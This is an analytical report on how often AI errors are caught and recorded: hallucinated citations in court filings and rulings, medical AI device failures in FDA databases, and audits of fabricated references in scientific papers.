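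The same reasoning applies to pro se litigants. Their opponents usually have lawyers who can check the litigants' filings. When neither side has a lawyer, checking is harder, because the free database CourtListener lacks roughly 10% of the citations in Liu and colleagues' collection of real briefs, and some commercial services charge up to $100 a search. Judges may also treat pro se litigants more gently. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York state cases involving AI mistakes in a year. Six involved pro se litigants, and none of the non-lawyers received a big fine. Charlotin can still list a ruling that only gives a warning, but a judge who doesn't mean to punish anyone has less reason to write a ruling.

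### Sullivan & Cromwell's letter

Large firms may also be better at dealing with a mistake before a judge rules on it. Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street firm with more than 900 lawyers, nearly did this in April 2026 in a New York bankruptcy case involving the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate.

Sullivan & Cromwell had filed an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner pointed out some of the errors in a public filing, according to The Star's *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge, learned of the problem on Thursday 16 April. He called Boies Schiller the next day to thank them and apologize, and on Saturday he sent the judge, Martin Glenn, a letter with a three-page list of corrections. The firm also filed a clean version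 of the motion.

Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counted roughly 40 corrections. Some fixed ordinary human slips, but many of the others concerned passages that did not appear in the real cases the firm had cited. Dietderich told Glenn that before using AI, the firm's lawyers must complete training in which they are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion had not followed the policy. Insurance Journal (2026), in a story from Reuters, reported that a second review, meant to catch bad citations whatever their source, also missed the errors.

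So the large firm's internal checks failed, and an equally formidable opponent, Boies Schiller, caught the errors. David Lat recalls in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* that Boies Schiller had to confess AI errors of its own the year before. Mata's lawyers spent weeks defending their brief, which forced Judge Castel to write about it. Dietderich instead gave Glenn a full confession within two days, and Glenn does not seem to have issued a ruling about the errors since. Without a ruling, the episode would not meet Charlotin's usual rule, and a study like Pfefferkorn's would not count it. The episode became widely known anyway because the letter was public and the firm is famous. A similar letter from an obscure firm would probably have attracted no reporters.

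A large firm can still end up on the record even if it responds promptly. Days before a hearing, Gordon Rees repaid more than $55,000 in legal fees to the firms that had accused it, but the judge still published a reprimand of the lawyer involved. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Chicago case in which a judge ordered a big firm to pay $49,500 over a brief that misrepresented fourteen points of law. In Britain, Pinsent Masons referred itself to its regulator in May 2026 after what LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) calls a "public admonishment".

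On the California figures, a small-firm lawyer is three to six times as likely as a large-firm lawyer to be in the record. The two groups could still be making mistakes at the same rate if a small firm's bad citation were also three to six times as likely to end in a ruling. Differences in opponents and apologies could conceivably have that effect, though it would be a large one. Without data on either, the most natural reading is that small firms do err somewhat more and that selection exaggerates the gap.

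### Errors that take longer to find

The Sullivan & Cromwell motion also illustrates a change in the errors. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up an invented case and find that it doesn't exist. A reader has to open a real case and search its text to catch a false quotation. A misstated holding, or wrong account of what the court decided, takes even longer to catch because the reader has to understand the decision.

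Liu and colleagues' benchmark gives some idea of how much harder this is, at least for software. It contains 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs and 300 AI-written statements of what a case decided, only 42 of which were correct. The GPT-5 system's overall success rate was 84.4%, but the rate varied widely by type of error.

| Planted error | What a checker has to do | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
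| Case that does not exist | Look up the citation | 100% |
| Name of one case with the citation of another | Look up the citation and compare names | 100% |
| Altered quotation | Search the text of the case | 95.2% |
| Misstated holding | Read and understand the case | 83.2% |
| Wrong page number | Find a copy with the official page numbers | 52.8% |

The page-number result mostly reflects missing data, since free copies of a decision often lack the official page numbers. The perfect score for nonexistent cases is also slightly inflated, because Liu and colleagues invented the series of law reports as well as the volume and page, while a chatbot usually names a real series. Citations invented by chatbots can look more like the mismatched names in the second row. The citation for *Varghese*, for example, led to a different case. The planted misquotations, however, were unusually subtle, because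 they changed only a word or two.

OpenAI has since superseded GPT-5, and Liu and colleagues also tested a newer model from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8. Its F1 score was higher, at 68.8% against GPT-5's 55.0%, because about three-quarters of the errors it flagged were real. But it found only 62.8% of all the errors, and it still caught more of the nonexistent cases (93.5%) than of the misstated holdings (66.4%). These results are for software checking short excerpts, and a lawyer reading a 40-page brief may do better or worse on any type of error.

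Judges have noticed the same shift. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that hallucinations now often take the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". Elrod is chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The brief before her contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. Fifteen of the quotations were attributed to court decisions and the other to an opponent's brief. In one of the misrepresentations, the brief cited a decision as reversing a penalty that the court had upheld.

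The brief was a reply, normally the last brief in an appeal, so the other side had no routine chance to answer it. The judges themselves listed its errors three months after the lawyer filed it. She blamed public case databases. The court checked the summaries on those sites, concluded that she had used AI, and fined her $2,500. Few trial judges could put that much work into one brief.

Elrod's "often" is an impression, but Demir's tally of Charlotin's list is consistent with it. More than two-fifths of the matters involve a real authority that does not support the argument. The share would probably be higher if uncaught errors were included. For example, if readers caught 90% of fake cases and 30% of misstated holdings (invented figures), a record with equal numbers of each would mean that misstated holdings were three times as common in the filings.

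Invented cases are also much easier to attribute to AI than misstated ones, which makes the imbalance worse. Lawyers were stretching precedents long before chatbots, so a judge who finds a misstated holding may blame carelessness or aggressive advocacy. Some of the misstatements on Charlotin's list could therefore be ordinary human errors.

Changes in the models may be leading lawyers to make errors that are harder to spot. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model. About a quarter of the citations from early versions were to nonexistent cases or gave the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Over the same period, the models shifted from citing landmark cases to citing more obscure ones, which a judge is less likely to know from memory. The experiment did not count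 false quotations or misstated holdings, so it can't directly confirm Elrod's impression.

An opponent who opens the cited cases can still find these errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a man challenging a change to his military health coverage found fabricated quotations in a government lawyer's brief. But a partial correction can make an error harder to find. Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations and left the false statements of law in place. Readers could then no longer catch the problem by searching the cited case for the quoted words.

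### Fakes in judges' own rulings

Invented cases have also made it into court orders. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia case behind Ars Technica's story on overlooked AI errors, a woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce. The judge refused, in an order that relied on two fictitious cases. Busy trial judges often ask the winning side to write the order, and her ex-husband's lawyer appears to have drafted this one. When the woman pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal, the lawyer responded with 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant, including one supporting a request for legal fees. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

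Senator Grassley questioned two federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, whose own staff had used AI tools. Wingate had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law, and the state's lawyers asked him to explain the errors in his order. Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company, CorMedix, whose lawyers then wrote to him about false quotations and misreported case outcomes in his ruling. Both judges told Grassley that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

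In all three cases, the side that had just lost found the errors. A losing party has a strong reason to check a ruling line by line, while the winner has little to gain from discovering that the ruling relies on a fake case. Mississippi and CorMedix also had lawyers with time to do this. Someone who loses without a lawyer may not know how to look up the cases, and may not be able to pay for an appeal if one of them is fake.

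Sometimes no opponent is looking for errors, as with default judgments or the divorce order of a couple who have already agreed on the terms. This is a practical concern because judges use AI themselves. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes a Northwestern University study which found that over 60% of federal judges use AI tools in their judicial work. Most of that use may be harmless, but the judge who signs an unopposed ruling is the only check on its mistakes, while a lawyer's filing is also read by an opponent.

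## How many failures of medical AI reach a public database?

American law requires companies to report certain failures of the medical devices they sell, including devices that use AI, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the reports. By 2026 the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The fullest study found only 943 reports about such devices from a 14-year period, while the FDA receives more than two million device reports every year. Most of the AI devices that companies have recalled have no matching report, which suggests that many failures never reach the database, though safe products could explain part of the gap.

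### What companies and hospitals must report

The duty to report depends on who learns of the problem and how bad it is. The table condenses the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| Who learns of it | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Tell the FDA within 30 days | Tell the FDA within 30 days | Tell the FDA within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure |
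| Importer | Tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | Tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | Tell the manufacturer within 30 days, on the same condition |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | Tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Tell the manufacturer within 10 working days | No duty |
| Doctor's office or patient | No duty | No duty | No duty |

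A death is reportable if the reporter believes the device caused it or may have been a factor. According to a lecture slide hosted by Bibliotheca Alexandrina that summarizes the rule, a serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. The malfunction test uses the word "likely", but UTMB's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, a university policy page, treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury is merely "not remote".

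Each deadline runs from the day somebody becomes aware of the problem, so a company that never hears of an error never has to report it. If a radiologist notices that a program has missed a tumor and corrects the reading, nobody is harmed, so the hospital doesn't have to tell the manufacturer or the FDA. This is the most common kind of AI failure, and it becomes public only if a doctor chooses to report it.

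Device reports have traditionally gone into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* warns that these reports can't show how common a problem is, because people under-report, reports contain errors, nobody has verified the cause, and the agency doesn't know how often people use each device. Companies must also keep a file of complaints and decide which ones are reportable, and the rest stay in that file.

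One entry can also cover several failures. Since 2018 the FDA has let some manufacturers report malfunctions in quarterly summaries, and 552 of the 903 AI devices in a study of recalls were eligible. An older summary program kept reports out of public view. The FDA closed that program in 2019 and released millions of reports dating back to 1999, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*.

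In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system for all the products it regulates, and planned to move device reports there by the end of May. Chen (2026), in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, describes it as replacing MAUDE. Reports should appear almost immediately, and users can chart them. However, Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the duty to report has not changed, so a failure that nobody had to report in 2025 still doesn't have to be reported.

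### What 943 reports contain

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched FDA-cleared AI devices to reports in MAUDE. Their data cover 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Of these reports, 857 (91%) are labelled "malfunction", 84 "injury" and two "death". For devices without AI, 77% of reports are labelled "malfunction".

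Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes in patients' samples has 319, mostly for naming the wrong microbe. A DarioHealth home glucose meter, which shows blood sugar readings in a phone app, has 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the AI reports, compared with about 85% for other devices. The 98% is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by product type, because a device normally belongs to one type and the four most-reported types together have 776 reports, or 82%. The AI reports are heavily concentrated either way, but they may not be more concentrated than reports about other devices.

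Both leading products give answers that users can check quickly. A laboratory can identify a microbe by another method, and a person with diabetes can take a second reading. Radiology software, which makes up about three-quarters of AI devices, rarely gives answers that are so easy to check. QAS, the FDA's code for programs that flag urgent scans to radiologists, has two reports in the whole period.

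Many of the reports lack basic facts. Babic and colleagues counted a field as missing if it was blank or said "No information".

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The paper's counts of missing entries on health professionals come to 65% of the AI reports, not 73%, which still leaves a wide gap. Missing locations are a particular problem with AI because a program can work well in one hospital and badly in another whose patients differ, and researchers can't look for that pattern in reports that omit the location. Companies sometimes try to fill the gaps and fail. In one case, DarioHealth noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

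Even the completed fields can be misleading. Both reports labeled "death" involved users of the Dario meter. In November 2018 a woman phoned to report that her husband had died, and it later became clear that his death was unrelated to the meter. In February 2019 a caller reported the death of a user who had many health problems, with no sign that the meter was involved. Under the FDA's own rule, neither report should carry that label. These 14 years of reports therefore contain no death that anyone attributed to the device, but that doesn't establish that the device caused none.

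An injury report about HeartFlow, a program that assesses blood flow to the heart, has a similar flaw. A patient received a negative result in January 2019, later developed serious chest pain, and needed urgent treatment after a scan showed that the result was wrong. The error came to light only because the patient got worse. The company investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software, but a researcher who didn't read the narrative would count this as an injury caused by AI.

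*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an earlier study of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% of the reports described actual harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% near misses. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that passive reports like these rarely distinguish problems with the AI from problems with the hardware, the data transfer or the user.

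### Careful companies and quiet ones

Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers of the microbe identifier and the glucose meter may simply be unusually diligent about reporting, and warn against concluding from these counts that the two products are the most dangerous AI devices on the market. Many of the Dario reports concern users' own errors, such as a man's use of an expired cartridge of test strips, and a less scrupulous company might not have filed them.

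In a hypothetical example, two devices each fail 1,000 times a year. One company runs a helpline, logs every call and files 300 reports. The other hears from hospitals only when someone is badly hurt, and files three. Judged by report counts alone, the first device looks a hundred times worse, although both fail equally often.

How often a device is used also matters. A person with diabetes may check their blood sugar several times a day, so a popular meter has far more chances to fail than a program that reads a few scans a week.

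Having few reports doesn't show that a device rarely fails. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients' heart rhythms and alarms remotely, has two reports, both describing emergency alerts that didn't reach the intended recipients. Neither failure caused severe harm, but the same fault could have killed someone. It may have happened only twice, or it may have happened more often and gone unreported because staff usually noticed the patient's condition before anyone realized an alert was missing.

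### Recalls without reports

Recalls offer a rough test of how complete MAUDE is. In a recall, a company corrects or withdraws a product because of a known problem. If MAUDE captured most serious problems, most recalled devices should appear in it.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and found that companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). They searched MAUDE for every device by name, and also searched the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries. They wanted to predict recalls, but their figures also show how many devices had any report.

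| AI devices | Number | With a report in MAUDE | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 43 | 14 | 33% |
| Not recalled | 860 | 38 | 4% |
| All | 903 | 52 | 6% |

Two-thirds of the recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE. The European notices cover a few of these, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices appear in neither source.

That one-third is probably the nearest thing to a measured reporting rate for medical AI, but it could be too low or too high. Some recalls fix a fault that the company found in its own tests before it could hurt anyone, which may not call for a report. Matching by name also misses reports that use a different name for the product. Both problems make the record look less complete than it is. But a device counts as reported if it has a single report, even if hundreds of its failures went unrecorded. Reports can also prompt recalls, so faulty devices that were never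 recalled are probably even less likely to have a report. The share of individual failures that reach MAUDE could therefore be far below a third.

Recall counts also depend on the method. Only a few months later, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled. Some were recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recall events, 109 of them caused by diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for comparable devices in general. The count excludes software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, and a quiet update may be the usual way to fix a fault in AI.

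Publicly traded companies accounted for 53% of the AI devices but 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues wonder whether investors push these companies to launch too early. That may be so, but large companies also sell more units and can afford bigger safety departments, so their faults are more likely to appear and be found. After adjustment for company type, devices without reported clinical validation had nearly three times the odds of a recall. Better detection is a less plausible explanation for that result, since a company that skips validation is unlikely to be the most vigilant afterwards.

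### Failures that don't fit the form

Each MAUDE report describes one event involving one device, and some AI failures can't be detected from one such event, however careful the reporter is.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that tells a patient he has an 80% chance of a disease, but he turns out to be healthy. This isn't necessarily an error, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Now suppose the program gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease. If the prediction were right, about 80 would have it, with a standard deviation of four (the square root of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2). Thirty is more than 12 standard deviations below 80, so the program is plainly wrong. Yet none of the 70 healthy patients has an event to report. Only someone who compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes can find the fault.

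Performance can also decline after a device reaches the market, because the patients change or because the relationship between their symptoms and the disease changes. Researchers call both kinds of change drift. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a risk model that the Veterans Health Administration used nationwide. Over time it produced more false positives, and a smaller share of the patients it flagged were at risk. Researchers discovered this by tracking the model's results across the population. An individual doctor probably could not have identified a specific malfunction to report or the day it occurred.

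Bias against a group raises the same difficulty. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raises more false alarms for pale patients. Each patient with a false alarm has a biopsy and is relieved by the result. Detecting the bias requires comparing error rates across skin tones, and the form has no place for such a comparison.

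When software and a doctor both miss a tumor, there may be no report because nobody knows about the miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a program and a radiologist working independently would each miss 10% of tumors. Together they should miss only 1%. But if the radiologist trusts the program and overlooks half of the tumors it misses, together they miss 5%. Clinicians do rely on AI, even when it is wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a deliberately biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians an explanation of the AI's output did not significantly help. If the tumor is found a year later, the patient and the hospital may well blame the radiologist or assume that the tumor is new.

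Failures are also hard to attribute to AI when it is only a small part of a machine. Nearly a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list (399 of 1,614) are imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, in which AI typically sharpens the picture or helps to position the patient. If a technician reports a poor image at all, they will probably report it as a scanner problem.

Babic and colleagues point out that software that is merely useless can also go unreported. Doctors who find a triage program unhelpful will stop looking at it, but they have no reason to tell the manufacturer, and the manufacturer has no malfunction to report. The hospital may go on paying for the program.

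### Less to see in other countries

Despite its faults, MAUDE is more open than most of its counterparts abroad. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) found public sources only in the United States, Britain and Australia. The British source contains manufacturers' notices of corrections they have made, not reports from hospitals or patients.

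Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, compared 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which devices use AI. China and India collect reports on device harms but keep the databases closed, and Singapore opens its own only to manufacturers and health professionals. The European Union's shared database had no section for device harms yet, so each member state kept its own records. (The EU's separate duty to report serious AI incidents does not fill that gap for the public.)

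Ong and colleagues had to start from AI products they already knew, find the regulators' codes for those products, and then screen everything else under the same codes by hand, because automated text analysis was not accurate enough. They compare the result to driving in severe fog, where a driver can avoid a truck but not smaller obstacles. Their method would miss an AI product that nobody on the team had heard of and that was filed under an unusual code.

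Many of the people best placed to report failures don't know the rules. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* describes a European Society of Radiology survey in which only 29% of respondents who use AI devices considered themselves familiar with the regulations on devices and on monitoring them after sale. Kale and colleagues list other reasons device harms in general go unreported: staff don't connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting is uncommon.

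### Medical AI that isn't a medical device

Much of the AI in medicine lies outside these systems. Under the legal definition quoted in *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* (Ceross and Bergmann, 2021), whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells a general chatbot doesn't usually offer it as a diagnostic tool, even if doctors and patients use it that way. Many note-taking programs count as office software. A hospital that builds a model for its own wards isn't selling a product, and there is usually no outside manufacturer to notify.

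Most of what is known about these tools comes from outside researchers who chose to investigate them. The best-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the medical records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals without FDA clearance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, about eight alerts for every case it caught.

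Nobody at the bedside could have known that the model was missing two cases in three. Wong and colleagues found out because they had every patient's outcome, including the outcomes of patients who had triggered no alert. Their study did not show how many patients the misses harmed, so Sebin and Karaman Sebin rightly cite it as evidence of a hazard and not of injuries. In 2022 STAT, a medical news site, reported that Epic had replaced the model with an overhauled version and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients. Local training should improve accuracy, but it also means that a fault found at one hospital may reveal little about the model at another.

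Invented passages in medical transcription were discovered in much the same way. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran about 13,000 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, such as added violence or false claims about a person. The recordings were research interviews, many with people who had a language disorder, so the rate may not hold for a doctor's office. But in October 2024 the Associated Press reported that some 30,000 clinicians used a Whisper-based note-taking tool from the company Nabla, and that the tool erased the original audio for data safety reasons.

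Deleting the audio may protect patients' privacy, but it also removes the only independent evidence of what they said. A doctor who signs the note that evening has to rely on memory to catch anything the software invented. OpenAI has since released transcription models that it describes as more accurate, so the 1% figure is out of date, but a note is still difficult to check without a recording.

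In a more recent audit at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers read the records of 1,469 visits in which a language model had given clinicians chatbot-style advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and that 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. The model also fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure, and no serious harm that the investigators attributed to the tool. A database of complaints would probably have recorded few of these harms or benefits, and it would certainly not have shown that the two roughly balanced.

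### Can fractions from drugs and older devices fill the gap?

Researchers have measured how often harms from drugs go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared official reports with reactions found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

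In 1986 the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found that less than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, compared with the about 4.5% of patient harms in the inspector general's review that hospitals reported to outside bodies. The more serious device problems were less likely to reach the FDA. Hospitals had no legal duty to report at the time, so the fraction may well have risen since.

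These figures make it plausible that only a few percent of medical AI failures reach a regulator, but drug reactions are an imperfect comparison. A drug reaction usually shows in the patient's body, and a doctor who sees a rash after a new prescription knows to suspect the drug. When software misses a diagnosis, the patient has the disease they would have had anyway, so the failure can go unnoticed. For these misses, 6% is probably too high. It may be too low for a glucose meter, whose owner can phone the company about an odd reading. Software also keeps logs, so manufacturers could in principle detect many more of their own failures.

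Applying these fractions to the known reports doesn't give a reliable count of failures. If the 943 reports were 6% of all failures, there would have been about 16,000. If they were 1%, there would have been about 94,000. In both cases, 63% of the estimated failures would involve one microbe identifier and one glucose meter, because those two products account for 63% of the reports. The same arithmetic gives between 33 and 200 failures in 14 years for software that flags urgent scans, but it starts from only two reports, far too few to estimate how often such a program overlooks a stroke.

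## What did a check of 2.5 million medical papers for invented references find?

*Fabricated citations*, a letter in The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), describes a computer check of the references in 2,471,758 medical papers. The audit found that 2,810 of the papers cited publications that don't exist, and that publishers had taken action on only about 45 of those papers. Because a computer can look up millions of references without waiting for a complaint, the audit gives both a rate of failure and the share of failures publicly corrected. Nobody has both figures for court filings or medical devices. Reports about medical devices, for example, start with somebody noticing a problem, and nobody knows how many problems go unnoticed.

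### From 125 million references to 4,046

Topaz and colleagues extracted 125.6 million references from papers dated 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers. They kept the 97.1 million references (77%) that carried a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed index gives each article. They left out the other 23%, which were mostly references to websites, books and unpublished reports.

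Their program looked up each number in PubMed and in Crossref, a registry of publications, and compared the record with the paper's reference list. It flagged references that didn't match. Many mismatches are harmless, so one filter removed those that came from badly parsed files, and Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku removed those that looked like formatting slips. For example, one reference gave the title "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", which is probably a shortened version of a real title about people with intellectual disabilities.

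The program then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classified a reference as a real publication with the wrong identifier if the title appeared in any of them, and as fabricated if it appeared in none.

A check this large needs strict filters, because wrongly flagging one reference in 1,000 would have produced 97,000 false alarms, 24 times the number of fakes the audit reported. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a study of survey papers about language models, shows how inaccurate a check can be. Its first version reported a figure of 17%, but a recheck of 50 surveys from their source files put the rate of fabricated references at about 0.14%. Topaz and colleagues tested their own system by having three reviewers independently judge 500 entries, and concluded that 91% of the references flagged as fabricated really were.

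### One paper in 277

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in the 2,810 papers, and the rate rose steeply.

| Papers published in | Papers with a fabricated reference | Per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 22 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36 |

News stories often report a twelvefold increase. That is the increase in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold.

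Topaz told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks corrections to the scientific record, that 91% of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). The worst example he gave was a cancer-journal paper in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. In another journal, 11 papers on unrelated subjects from a single year shared the same two authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. This looks more like the work of an organized business than of a careless author.

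Review articles, which summarize earlier research, were 57% more likely than other papers to contain invented references. Topaz told Lin (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for a Chinese business newspaper, that this worries him because doctors' guidelines draw on reviews. But reviews have longer reference lists, as he acknowledged, so each reference in a review may be no more likely to be fake.

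### Which way the errors push

The audit can't show that AI wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues mention two other possible sources, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of fabricated papers. As a count of AI failures, 4,046 is therefore too high to the extent that people made up references themselves. The rise suggests that this is a small part of the total. Even if AI had nothing to do with the 2023 fakes and people kept inventing references at the same rate, they would account for only about 7% of the early 2026 rate. (Paper mills may have grown since 2023, but they can use chatbots too.)

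The sharpest increase in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz attributes the gap to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical papers usually take to get published, but publication time explains less than half of the gap. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a similar delay and suggest that the cause may be newer AI tools that search the web and generate citations automatically.

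False alarms also make the count slightly too high. If 9% of the flagged references were real, about 3,700 fakes would remain. If the false alarms were spread evenly over the period, there would be about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. Removing them would lower the 2023 rate substantially but barely change the 2026 rate, so the increase would be steeper.

The audit skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, which lowers its count of fakes, perhaps by a lot. An article that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so it is odd that any fake reference had one. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's story suggested that software at the publisher or the archive had attached the number of a similar-looking real article. If so, fakes that didn't resemble a real article would have received no number, and the audit would have skipped them.

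Chatbots attach wrong identifiers too. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews, and 35 of its 176 citations were fabricated. It supplied a DOI, another kind of identifier, for 33 of the fakes. Of those DOIs, 21 led to unrelated real articles and 12 led nowhere, so an audit that starts from working identifiers would miss those 12. Topaz and colleagues excluded about 28.5 million references. If one in 1,000 of those were fake, that would add 28,500 fakes, seven times the reported total.

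Topaz and colleagues also didn't measure recall, the share of all fakes that their system catches, so nobody knows how many fakes the filters mistook for formatting slips and left out of the count. On the other hand, the study covered only open-access papers, and Topaz says the fakes are concentrated in large open-access journals, so the results may overstate how common fakes are in medical publishing as a whole.

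Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacks considerable detail about its methods. The complaint is fair, but the errors that lower the count of 4,046 look much larger than those that raise it, so the count is probably close to a minimum.

### Other audits find more

A month before the Lancet letter, Nature's news team published its own analysis, Naddaf and Quill's *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (2026). The team used a tool from Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 randomly chosen publications from 2025, from five large publishers and in all subjects. Reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear.

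Sixty-five out of 4,000 is about 1.6%. Naddaf and Quill applied that rate to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 and estimated that more than 110,000 had an invalid reference. The estimate is rough because it assumes that five big publishers are typical. The count of 65 is also a minimum, because the tool rated a few hundred more publications as having some risk of containing fakes, and nobody checked those by hand.

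Computer scientists have checked their own conferences for invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, with most of the papers from 2025. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 invented citations in 53 of them, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

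| Audit | Publications checked, all from 2025 | Share with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers | 0.2% |
| GPTZero | Accepted NeurIPS papers | 1.1% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences | 2.6% |

Differences between fields explain some of this spread, since computer scientists were early users of language models. But Zhao and colleagues also studied PubMed Central and got a far higher figure than Topaz and colleagues. They searched for the titles of references with or without identifiers, and measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT. In August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references, or about 8,140 fakes in that month. That is twice the number the Lancet audit found in more than three years and,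 per reference checked, about 20 times the audit's rate for late 2025.

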